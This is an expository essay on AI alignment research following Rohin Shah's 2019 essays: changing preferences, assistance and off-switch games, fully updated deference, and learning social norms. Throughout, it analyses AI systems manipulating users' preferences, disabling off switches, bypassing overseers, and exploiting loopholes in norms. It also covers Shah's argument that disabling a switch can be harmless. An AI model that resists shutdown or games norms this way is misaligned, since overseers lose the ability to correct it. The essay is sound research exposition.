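All these raters judged badly by standards they already had, but an AI can also change a rater's standards. Suppose a woman scores an evening of reading at 6 and an evening of short videos at 4, and an app can gradually change her until she scores videos at 9 and reading at 2. Her ratings of the app would rise throughout. Shah compares this to a car that reports no error because it has moved its destination, Los Angeles.

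*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models such cases formally. It replaces the usual single reward function with a family of them, R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences, and the AI's actions can change θ. These functions can give the same event different scores, so someone has to choose which scores count. If the woman's original preferences count, the app should leave her alone, but the same rule would stop a teacher from giving her a taste for music she doesn't yet enjoy. If her final preferences count, the app should change her. If every version of her has to approve, hardly any influence is allowed.

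The paper compares eight definitions of alignment for this situation and finds that each may permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. It also shows that existing training methods can systematically reward questionable influence. Shah had been interested in a simpler model in which a person's reward changes for reasons outside the AI's control. In the comments on the reprinted Christiano essay, he said that such a model would break down once the AI could predict the changes. More frequent feedback can't settle which of the woman's preferences should count, because each new rating reflects the preferences she has by then.

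### Helping people judge

Shah expected AI tools to help people give feedback on difficult questions. Researchers have since tested two ways of doing this. One gives raters an AI assistant, and the other lets the AI decide most cases and leaves the doubtful ones to people. In the table, people's accuracy means the accuracy of the most common answer among several raters.

| Study | Task | AI alone | Unassisted people | Combined |
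|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues (2025) | 1,918 sentences to fact-check | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3%, or 91.3% with assistance |
| Xu and colleagues (May 2026) | 1,886 items, such as science questions and spotting deception | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues (October 2026) | 3,957 items related to safety | 65.3% | 62.5% | On average 0.3 points below the better of the two |

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had the clearest success. On the 280 sentences where their AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time, so it made sense to give those sentences to people. The researchers then tried nine kinds of assistance. Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict made them follow its mistakes. Showing only the web pages and quotations the AI had found helped when its verdict was right and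 did no harm when it was wrong. This benefit disappeared as the raters gained experience, and by then showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

The later studies covered more kinds of task and found less. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and that the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which items these were. When raters saw the AI's two most likely answers on doubtful items, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because people adopted correct suggestions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters. Choosing perfectly between the AI's answer and the people's would have given 78.0% accuracy, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But unassisted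 people were right on 36.7% of the questions the AI got wrong, and only 20.6% when they could see up to three of the AI's candidate answers.

This matters more for oversight than overall accuracy does, because a person who agrees with the AI's errors can't correct them. The raters in all three studies were online workers, and experts with more time might do better. Shi and colleagues also caution that their comparison between conditions doesn't establish that the assistance caused the difference.

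Jain and colleagues argue that people will have to stay involved even if AI becomes better than they are at judging facts, because human values keep changing and an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them. A commenter on a forum post about the work disagreed, arguing that a committee of people is a physical system, so an AI that is good enough at prediction can work out what the committee would say and act on that without the committee ever meeting. The commenter added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a predicted one. Bridgers replied that someone would still have to ask people to check whether the predictions were accurate, and keep asking as their values changed.

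## January 2019: why uncertainty about the reward does not guarantee safety

In *Human-AI Interaction*, Shah points out that an AI acting on its latest estimate of the reward has a reason to stop people from correcting that estimate. In the next essay, *Reward uncertainty*, he considers an AI that instead keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and takes all of them into account when it plans.

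An older essay on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, illustrates the difference with a delivery robot. The robot assigns a 60% probability to its user wanting a package at home and 40% to her wanting it at the office. One route home passes the restaurant where she is having lunch, and she will redirect the robot if it is going to the wrong place. Suppose a correct delivery is worth 1 and a detour around the restaurant subtracts 0.1. A robot that maximizes value according to its current best guess scores the detour at 0.9, because it will certainly reach her home. It scores the route past the restaurant at only 0.6, because she may send it to the office, which is worth nothing under that guess, so it avoids her. If the robot instead scores each plan by what she really wants, whatever that turns out to be, the detour is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and passing the restaurant is worth 1, so it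 has a reason to find her.

This works only if the robot can't influence her answer. In a forum discussion of a similar robot, a commenter imagined an AI that defines what the user wants as whatever she says when asked. If the office is farther away, that AI gains by pressuring her into saying "home." A sound learning method doesn't allow this. After asking, the robot's confidence in "home" may rise to 100% or fall to 0%, but the average over the possible answers must stay at 60%.

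### The assistance game

The formal version of this idea is the assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and others at Berkeley introduced in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and an AI act in the same environment. The game starts by drawing a set of reward parameters θ, which stand for what the person wants, from a known probability distribution. Only the person sees θ. At each step t, in state sₜ, the person takes an action hₜ, the AI takes an action aₜ, and both receive the same reward. Together they try to maximize

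J = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ) ]

where γ is the discount rate and the sum runs over all the steps. The AI has to infer θ from what the person does. The person therefore gains by showing the AI what she likes, and the AI gains by asking, or by acting in ways that lead her to reveal it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell used "assistance game" broadly, for any model in which an AI acts on a person's behalf and tries to optimize that person's utility.

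Shah warned readers not to mistake this for a design. He quoted Hadfield-Menell, who described it as a definition of how a person and a robot can be rational together when preferences are fixed and both can see the whole state of the world.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to shutdown. The AI can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to approve it or switch the AI off.

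Suppose the café owner's AI is deciding whether to book a concert for Friday. The concert is worth +10 if she wants a lively café and −10 if she wants a quiet one, and the AI puts the chance that she wants a lively one at 0.6. Booking without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the AI asks first and she always answers correctly, the concert goes ahead only when she wants it, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

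| | AI is 60% sure | AI is 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 2 | 9 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Ask an owner who never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Ask an owner who errs with probability e | 6 − 10e | 9.5 − 10e |
| Asking beats booking if | e is below 0.4 | e is below 0.05 |

When the two outcomes matter equally, the AI should ask the owner only if e, her chance of making a mistake, is lower than its own. As the AI learns more about her, she has to become more reliable for it to keep asking her.

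Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result for a perfectly rational person. Deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad. An AI that is already certain gains nothing by asking, and will bypass anyone who might make a mistake. For an imperfect person, they assume that the AI's belief about the action's value U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is then

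Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the AI go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and a correction is any decision that overrules what the AI would have done alone. The last term is what the AI would expect to lose if the switch worked at random. The first term is large when the AI is unsure and the person's decisions depend closely on what is good for her. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool has neither of these reasons to defer to the toddler, since its task is clear and the toddler can't judge its driving.

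Making the AI as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated an AI that received a noisy signal of what a customer wanted, and varied how noisy the AI assumed the signal was. The AI was most useful when that assumption was correct. More uncertainty made it defer more but also made it less helpful, and the loss in usefulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

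The probabilities in all these calculations are the AI's own beliefs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this explicit by separating what the robot believes from how nature picks the person's preferences. The owner is protected only if the AI's estimate of 60% is reasonable.

### What Shah thought this fixed

Shah says that uncertainty about the reward reverses an AI's dangerous incentive to protect its current estimate of the reward. The AI wants to keep learning instead, since a better estimate helps it earn more reward. Uncertainty also weakens its incentive to survive. If the owner reaches for the off switch, that is strong evidence that the AI is doing something she doesn't want, so the AI should let her press it, provided it considers her rational enough.

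The model leaves out other difficulties from his previous essay. It assumes that the owner knows exactly what she wants and that the AI starts with a correct model of her mistakes, which is very hard to supply, according to the November essays. The off-switch game also allows only three actions. A real AI could disable the switch, study the owner until it had nothing left to learn, and then do whatever it had concluded was best.

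### Obedience against performance

Shah also drew on *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which models a person who gives a robot an order at every step. The robot may follow or ignore each order. The reward is a weighted sum of an action's features. Only the person knows the weights, and the robot estimates them from the orders.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot that updates its beliefs correctly and then does what looks best never gets less reward on average than one that always obeys. The two get the same reward only if the person is perfectly rational. In the long run, the first robot follows an order only when the order was already the best choice. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, its eventual advantage over blind obedience is largest when the person is most erratic, though it then takes longer to learn.

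These results assume that the robot considers the right features. When Milli and colleagues added irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it should have but still did better than a robot that always obeys. When they removed relevant ones, it obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than if it had always obeyed. To detect missing features, they suggest having the robot follow its first ten orders and check, for each one, whether the reward that best explains that order would have led it to do the same thing. With the right features, it nearly always would. If it often wouldn't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

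*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about an AI that is uncertain about its reward and treats shutdown as evidence about it. Milli and colleagues considered this behavior a feature, while Ryan Carey considered it a bug.

### When the true reward is not on the list

Suppose the designers of the café's AI assumed that the owner wants concerts and left the AI uncertain only about whether she prefers jazz or rock. In fact, she wants a quiet café. The AI starts with even odds and assumes that she answers wrongly one time in ten. During a trial period, it has to ask her about every concert, and it proposes ten of each kind. She turns down all ten rock concerts and eight of the jazz concerts. She approves the other two without thinking because she is busy.

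If she wanted jazz, 12 of her 20 answers would be right and 8 would be mistakes, and if she wanted rock, it would be the reverse. The odds in favor of jazz are therefore (0.9/0.1)⁴, or 6,561 to one. The AI is now more than 99.9% sure that she wants jazz evenings, although she has rejected four out of five. It calculates that booking the next one is worth almost 10 and asking her first is worth only about 9, so when the trial ends it stops asking and books concerts that are each worth −10 to her.

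Bayes's rule works correctly here, but it compares only the explanations the AI was given, and both are bad. If the designers had given the quiet café explanation even a 1% initial chance, the same 20 answers would have raised it above 99.9%, because under it she made only two mistakes. A test like the one Milli and colleagues propose could also have caught the problem, since the AI expected about two mistakes in twenty and its favored explanation implies eight.

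*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example involving a programming error. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which and can tell the AI what to do. In 10% of runs, the AI has a sign error that makes it score the bad case at +54. An AI with the error always takes the risky action, because it scores that action at 2 or more whatever the person says. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of runs. No run is worth more than 2, so the average is at most 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

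An off switch makes no difference if the AI decides whether to obey it. If engineers hard-code the AI to stop when told, the person can order the safe action and shut down any AI that disobeys. Nine runs in ten then earn 1 and the rest earn 0, for an average of 0.9. But the faulty AI will avoid the switch if it can. Carey tried rewarding the AI for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes even a working AI shut itself down. A reward equal to what the AI would otherwise have earned works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the AI's total reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly raises that total, for instance because the AI can use the switch's parts for something else.

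People need an off switch most when everything else has failed, including the AI's model of what they want. Carey therefore argues that the switch should depend on one small, verified piece of code rather than on the whole reward model being right. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly proposes separate safety rewards that always take priority over the task reward.

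### Fully updated deference

People might tell an AI that is uncertain about its goal to let them shut it down because they know something about the goal that it doesn't. Yudkowsky objects that the AI may agree that they know more, but it can usually do better by learning what they know and staying on. Once it has learned everything it can, or "fully updated," it has no further reason to defer.

Suppose the AI in the off-switch game is 60% sure that its owner wants the concert booked, and she errs one time in ten. Asking her has an expected value of 5. If the AI can find out exactly what she wants by reading her messages, it can disable the switch, read them, and book the concert only if she wants it, which has an expected value of 6. In the game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined it, the person's decision is the only source of information about the goal. They had acknowledged that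 another source might give the AI a reason to disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The AI tries to serve human preferences, but it is uncertain only about the color, not about whether people want the paperclips. It would pay close attention if people objected to blue, but would have no way to understand an objection to paperclips.

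Shah accepted that an uncertain AI might disable its off switch, but he didn't think this was necessarily bad. If the true reward is among the possibilities the AI considers and has enough weight, an attempt to shut the AI down should make it change its mind and stop what it was doing. Once it finishes learning, it will know the true reward, which is by definition the right thing to maximize. If it ignored the switch then, it would be because it knew better than its users what they wanted.

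Shah returned to the point in his newsletter in October 2019. The off-switch game ends as soon as the person decides whether to switch the AI off, but in reality the AI could disable the switch and then do something it knows to be harmless, such as nothing, while it works out why people wanted to stop it. Shah called this "hardly a catastrophic outcome." He expected really bad outcomes only if the AI became confident in a wrong reward.

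This is a good answer to the claim that uncertainty is useless, and the café example supports it, since giving the true reward a 1% probability was enough. But it assumes that the designers' list of possible rewards is right, and the off switch is there in case it isn't. Shah concluded the same in the original essay, writing that we want an AI that accepts shutdown even when its reward model is wrong, and that reward uncertainty isn't sufficient for that.

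### Russell's case

Russell made the fullest case for building AI this way in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He thinks AI research went wrong by treating a machine as intelligent to the extent that it achieves its own objectives, which engineers have to specify in advance. In his alternative, a machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences. It is initially unsure what they are and learns about them ultimately from human behavior. Such a machine would ask questions, accept correction and allow people to turn it off.

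Russell was optimistic that industry would adopt this approach, because people will pay for machines that learn their preferences. Shah gave the example of an assistant that could schedule all his meetings the way he liked. Russell also hoped for mathematical guarantees that, however capable a machine's parts became, it would with very high probability serve people almost as well as any machine with the same hardware could. He said researchers were far from proving anything like this, and that such a proof applies to the real world only if its assumptions are true there.

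His answer to the problem of fully updated deference was that the AI should never rule out any reward. It could start with simple possibilities and add more complicated ones when the simple ones explained people's behavior badly. In the café, eight mistakes out of twenty would prompt the AI to look beyond jazz and rock. Shah thought this could work in principle, but he was unsure whether it was computationally feasible and how it would work with changing preferences.

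A commenter on the newsletter raised a deeper difficulty, that an AI might predict people as well as we do, or better, with a model that gives them quite different values, perhaps one in which "human" and "killed" aren't natural categories. Shah said he would count that as a wrong belief about the reward. The commenter worried that calling it wrong would make people expect enough data to correct it. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof justifies the worry. Adding the true reward to the list saved the café owner because the AI already had a fair idea of how often she made mistakes. If it also had to consider that she might reject exactly the concerts she loves, her answers could not show which reward was the true one. For this reason, another critic on LessWrong called the uncertainty a red herring, arguing that choosing an updating rule that ends at the right goal is the same problem as choosing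 the right goal.

Shah disagreed with the book mainly about how people will build powerful AI. He thought it might come from learning alone, without the conceptual advances Russell expected. In that case, he said, even if researchers knew how an AI ought to reason about its uncertainty, they wouldn't know how to make a neural network reason that way.

### Off-switch games with private information

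In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and found that an AI may bypass even a perfectly rational person whose interests it shares. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows whether the code it has is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

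| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under this policy, the user knows the code is modern whenever the AI asks.

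Giving the user more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, when the user can see only the first digit, the AI always asks. When she can see the full version number, under the best joint policy the AI runs one type of code without asking, and the average rises from 1 to 1.33. Letting the AI send a few more messages can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer if it can tell the user everything it has observed. In the file example this takes one word, "legacy" or "modern," and raises the average to 2, but a highly capable AI may know far more than it can explain.

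In these examples, bypassing the user benefits her because the AI maximizes exactly what she wants. Garber and colleagues still find this worrying because a payoff function may not capture all of someone's preferences. Their models are small and last one round, and the paper leaves open how often such cases arise in practice. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game AI will shut down when it should if certain conditions hold, but those conditions are hard to meet. Among other things, the AI must know everything the person has observed, and the person must never request shutdown unnecessarily.

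### An assistance game in Minecraft

Shah and several colleagues argued in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that assistance games have advantages besides deference. As Garber and colleagues summarize, methods such as RLHF learn a reward and then act on it, whereas an assistance game combines the two. The AI can therefore choose actions partly for what it will learn from them. An AI helping with the concert could arrange the chairs, which are needed for any kind of music, and ask about the band when the owner comes back.

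For years researchers could test this only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues tested it with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in *AssistanceZero* (2025). In their version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and an AI assistant helps without knowing what the house should look like. Both players gain a point for each correct block change and lose one for each incorrect change.

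With the standard algorithm PPO, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. It did slightly better when the researchers rewarded it only for its own blocks, but they warned that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. Their method trains a neural network to predict the finished house and the person's next action, then uses these predictions to search for a good move, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess.

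They compared it with an assistant trained to predict the person's moves and another that had also learned to imitate a human expert. A simulated person, based on recordings of five players, built 1,000 houses with each assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
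| Imitates an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The researchers then asked 16 people to build the same house alone and with each of three assistants, in varying order. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated the helpfulness of AssistanceZero at 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. If AssistanceZero built the walls too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the rest, which is the kind of learning from correction that Shah hoped for.

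The result depended on the model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight such models, and the assistants trained with a rational or Boltzmann-rational model did worst. The best model combined imitation of real players with planning.

They argue that assistance games also remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's reward depends on the true goal and not on what the person thinks of its work. That holds for the training reward, but Garber and colleagues cite theoretical work by Scott Emmons and others in which the AI in an assistance game has a reason to interfere with what the person can see. The Minecraft experiment measured helpfulness and had no off switch. It also avoided the two hardest problems in the café example. The network could represent every possible house, so the true goal was never missing from the list, and the players always knew what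 they wanted, because the game could show them a transparent blueprint of it.

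## January 2019: learning social norms instead of values

In *Following human norms*, Shah argued that an AI only has to avoid mistakes bad enough to stop us from learning and building better systems. As long as we can keep doing that, he reasoned, we are probably fine, even if the AI doesn't do exactly what people want. He expected ordinary AI research to keep teaching machines what to do. He wanted safety research to make progress on teaching them what *not* to do, because he thought catastrophe comes when a machine hasn't learned that.

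People already solve a version of this problem. Children learn not to litter, take other people's things or say certain things in public. Hardly anyone could write down their own values, but most people pick up their society's norms quite well. Shah took this as a sign that norms may be much easier to learn than values, though he didn't claim that learning norms was easier than other approaches, such as corrigibility. Researchers can also check their progress on norms, because they know many to test a system on, whereas they have no agreed list of values.

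### How norms differ from values

Suppose the café owner asks an AI to fill her empty tables on Friday evenings. An AI that maximizes her values would have to know how much full tables matter to her compared with everything else, while one that follows norms has to know that it mustn't post fake reviews or pester people who have asked it to stop. Within those limits, it can offer a discount, book a band or put a sign on the pavement.

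A commenter on the essay identified three differences between norms and values, and Shah agreed with all of them. Most norms forbid things, although some require action, such as helping an injured person in the street. Norms also leave many actions acceptable, so no single policy follows them best, whereas a reward function ranks every policy. Finally, norms belong to groups. A robot's owner may not care which side of the road people drive on, but she wants the robot delivering her milk to use the same side as everyone else. Researchers could study each feature separately, but Shah was more hopeful about work that covered all three.

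Because of the last feature, he doubted that norm-following counts as narrow value learning, even though he put it in the chapter on that subject. In his newsletter, *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, he wrote that narrow value learning can work with a single person, while inferring norms probably needs a group. He suggested building on research areas such as ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent joins a team, such as a soccer team, without any chance to coordinate beforehand. He thought the whole safety problem could fairly be described as dropping an AI into a "team" of humans.

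### What success would look like, and what could go wrong

If this approach works, people stay in charge of the future's direction and use AI to make better decisions and invent things faster. To someone in 2019, the result would look like superhuman intelligence. Anyone who still wanted an AI to settle space and arrange it according to human values could first spend a long time working out what those values are. Shah noted that this resembles the outcome of Drexler's comprehensive AI services.

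He listed several problems with learning norms that a successful version of ambitious value learning wouldn't have. Powerful AI will probably change technology quickly, and new technology may need new norms, which a norm-following AI might be unable to develop or adopt in time. Norms may also rule out useful novelty. AlphaGo would probably never have played move 37 if it had been trained to follow human norms for Go. Machine learning mostly involves maximizing something, while norms work more like limits on behavior, so it isn't obvious how to train a competitive system to follow them.

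The most serious problem is that a goal-directed AI will look for the nearest strategy that the norms don't forbid. If the café's AI is forbidden to write fake reviews, it could give free cake to anyone who writes a glowing one. If the owner forbids that too, it could offer the cake only to customers who already seem delighted. One commenter gave a more dangerous example, a norm under which people may say whatever they like and are encouraged to be interesting. This norm does little harm among people, but a superhuman AI could follow it by producing a string of words that hacks the listener's brain.

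When asked how much this worried him, Shah said it was too early to tell. He thought such loopholes were very likely if the norms were fixed in advance, but that things might be fine if the norms kept changing as fast as the world did. The scheme's safety therefore depends on people noticing each loophole and objecting before it does serious damage. They can do this in the free cake example, but perhaps not in the string of words example.

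Another commenter proposed starting from written law, but gave an example of why written rules would not be enough. A robot that never enters a home uninvited will stand outside while someone inside needs rescuing from a fire. Shah agreed that written rules were a good place to start, but he expected an AI to have to infer the rest from what people do and say. *Law-Following AI* later made a full proposal for AI agents that obey human laws.

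### Contracts that leave things out

Shah took much of this from *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), which compares a reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would say what the worker gets for every action in every possible situation, and economists have known for decades that nobody can write one. People can't foresee everything, and even what they do foresee may be too expensive to put into words or impossible for a court to check. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't mention rotten peas, but neither side means that the buyer must pay for them.

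Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that engineers should expect every reward function to be wrong somewhere and design for that. Economists argue that if a school pays teachers by test scores, they will neglect whatever the tests don't measure, so a flat salary may lead to better teaching. Similarly, an engineer who can't reliably reward a self-driving car for courtesy may do better to reward it less strongly for speed.

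Their main argument uses the example of a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. Someone later puts a vase in its path, and because the reward mentions only boxes, the robot knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract also mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase, because the society around her supplies the missing terms. She knows that if she broke it, she could lose money, her job or her reputation, and that she would feel bad about it.

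A fixed rule about vases wouldn't work in every context. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody minds a broken vase, unless the patients believe that the vase is sacred and that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want the AI to predict how the community would judge an action in context, and to count predicted condemnation as a loss, much as people feel shame at the thought of being criticized.

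Suppose the shortcut through the vase saves time worth 2, and the AI subtracts 20 times the probability that people would condemn it. On an ordinary day that probability is 90%, so the shortcut scores 2 − 18 = −16. In the emergency it is 5%, so the shortcut scores 2 − 1 = 1. The penalty has to depend on what people *would* think if they knew, because if it depended on whether they complained, the AI could avoid it by hiding the pieces.

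Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need norms from outside the reward function. Shah noted that they consider norms necessary for aligning AI with human values, whereas he thought norms were plausibly sufficient for avoiding catastrophe. The vase example supports their claim better than his, because it shows that a reward function without norms fails, but not that adding norms would stop a very capable AI from getting around them.

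### Reading norms off an unbroken vase

A robot might infer, without being told, that people don't break vases. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have usually arranged a room to suit themselves before a robot arrives. An intact vase in a busy room is therefore evidence that someone has been careful with it.

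Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, takes a candidate reward θ and considers every sequence of actions by which a person called Alice could have produced the present state s₀. It assumes she is Boltzmann-rational and adds up the probabilities:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(history | θ), over all histories that end in s₀

It then looks for the θ that makes the present state most probable, after allowing for a prior. Say Alice has crossed the room ten times and half of the convenient routes go through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, the chance that it survives is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If she does care and avoids it 99 times in 100, the chance is about 90%, which is over 900 times as high.

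The robot adds the inferred reward to a weighted version of the reward it was given, such as one for reaching a purple door. In small grid worlds, Shah and colleagues compared this robot with one that used only the given reward and two that penalized side effects. One of those two penalized any change in the room's features, and the other penalized making states harder to reach.

| Test | Given reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Simulating the past |
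|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the door without breaking a vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Also avoid breaking a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples, with no reward given | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries, when the reward includes this | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
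| The same, when the reward leaves it out | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that was never in Alice's way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that penalized change immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. The new algorithm correctly inferred from one missing battery and the running train that using batteries was fine. It also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because the evidence didn't distinguish that from her liking the train.

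The algorithm failed the last test because Alice would have left the vase intact whether or not she cared about it. When the researchers stopped telling it where she had started, it allowed for the possibility that she had walked past the vase, and it avoided breaking the vase. This weakness is serious for Shah's purpose because the catastrophes he wanted to prevent would mostly come from actions nobody has yet been able to take, and the present state of the world contains little evidence about those. In a similar example from Shah and colleagues, people want oxygen in the atmosphere but didn't put it there, so the algorithm wouldn't learn that they want it.

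The experiment also relied on hand-picked features and a perfect model of each grid. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced these with neural networks, and their program could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of the robot performing it. This was an advance in learning what to do rather than what not to do. Both papers also study the preferences of one agent, so neither tests whether an AI can learn the norms of a group.

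### Telling a norm from a habit

Common behavior is only a rough guide to a group's norms, since most drivers on a road may be speeding. Demski's main example in *Learning Normativity* is language. A child hears many slips and unfinished sentences but still learns correct usage, and doesn't learn it from rules, since even linguists are still working out the rules of grammar. People are also better at recognizing a correct sentence than at producing one, so they can correct themselves and keep improving.

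Demski concludes from this that an AI shouldn't assume norms maximize any set of values, because they come out of complicated negotiation among people, and that simply imitating people would copy their mistakes. He also wants the AI to treat no single source as final. A teacher may be wrong, a dictionary may contain a misprint, and a rule usually has exceptions. This avoids the overconfidence of the café AI that was certain about jazz, but the AI still needs a way to tell which behavior is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem therefore also applies to groups, although groups provide extra evidence because people often say when someone has broken a norm.

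Hadfield wants AI to concentrate on that evidence. In a 2025 talk, *Alignment is social*, she called for "normatively competent" AI, meaning AI that can work out what is acceptable in an unfamiliar community. She thinks giving AI a list of norms won't achieve this. A model that has learned it is bad to draw only white men may apply the rule to a picture of German soldiers in 1943, whereas a graphic designer would ask what the picture was for.

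Hadfield's group was testing whether an AI agent joining a simulated community learns the community's rules better if it pays special attention to what members punish. Some of the rules were "silly", meaning they had no direct effect on anyone's welfare, so the agent couldn't guess them by working out what would be sensible. Hadfield argues that silly rules help human groups maintain their whole system of rules. She described the work as under way and gave no scores.

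An AI that correctly predicts what a community punishes may learn norms that many of us would want it to reject, such as a ban on marrying outside one's caste. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want the AI to read a community's norms "whatever its content". This makes the method general but leaves open which communities the AI should obey.

### Norms for an assistant

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, answer this partly by tying norms to the AI's role. They accept a learned reward for narrow jobs such as buying groceries, where people will usually trade price against quality. But they argue that a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant instead of maximizing its user's preferences. It should admit that it may not know what the user wants, leave hard choices to her, let her values develop without manipulating them, and refuse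 to harm other people for her.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that developers already do something like this without saying so. When companies train a model on human feedback, they often ask raters whether an answer is harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it. The ratings are evidence about a standard, which changes how a company should combine them. For example, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto over whether a model writes out copyrighted stories, even if most users might enjoy it. They want the people affected to negotiate the standards for each kind of AI, and expect different systems to have different ones.

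Developers' published standards partly follow this approach. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 mostly describes values and calls for good judgment, but it also contains a short list of things Claude must never do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. These prohibitions limit Claude's own actions without giving it the goal of preventing biological attacks, and it can always obey all of them at once by declining to act. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by their source. Some rules apply regardless of what a developer or user says, and others are defaults that they can change.

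Like Shah's norms, both documents therefore forbid some things and leave a wide choice among the rest, but a company wrote each of them and decides how to revise it. Hadfield objects that a constitution means little without institutions to settle what it requires. Phrases like "due process" are deliberately vague so that they can outlast their writers, and courts have rules about who may argue, what counts as evidence and how judges resolve disagreements. ICML's abstract for *Alignment is social* lists two remedies: training models to justify their behavior in debate, and having human juries oversee it. The UK cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5 showed that good rules also don't guarantee good behavior.

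### Norms that conflict or change

Engineers who try to program norms find that norms don't behave like ordinary safety constraints. Neufeld (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, points out that people can break a norm, that one norm can override another, and that breaking one can create a new duty. For example, if the café's AI leaks a customer's address, it should tell her, but the rule "never leak an address" doesn't cover what to do after a leak.

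AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) explains a method that gives the agent a separate reward for each duty. Suppose the AI earns 10 for keeping the address private and 4 for confessing to a leak. It will protect the address, and confess if it fails. But if the engineer sets the second reward at 12, the AI earns more by leaking the address and then confessing.

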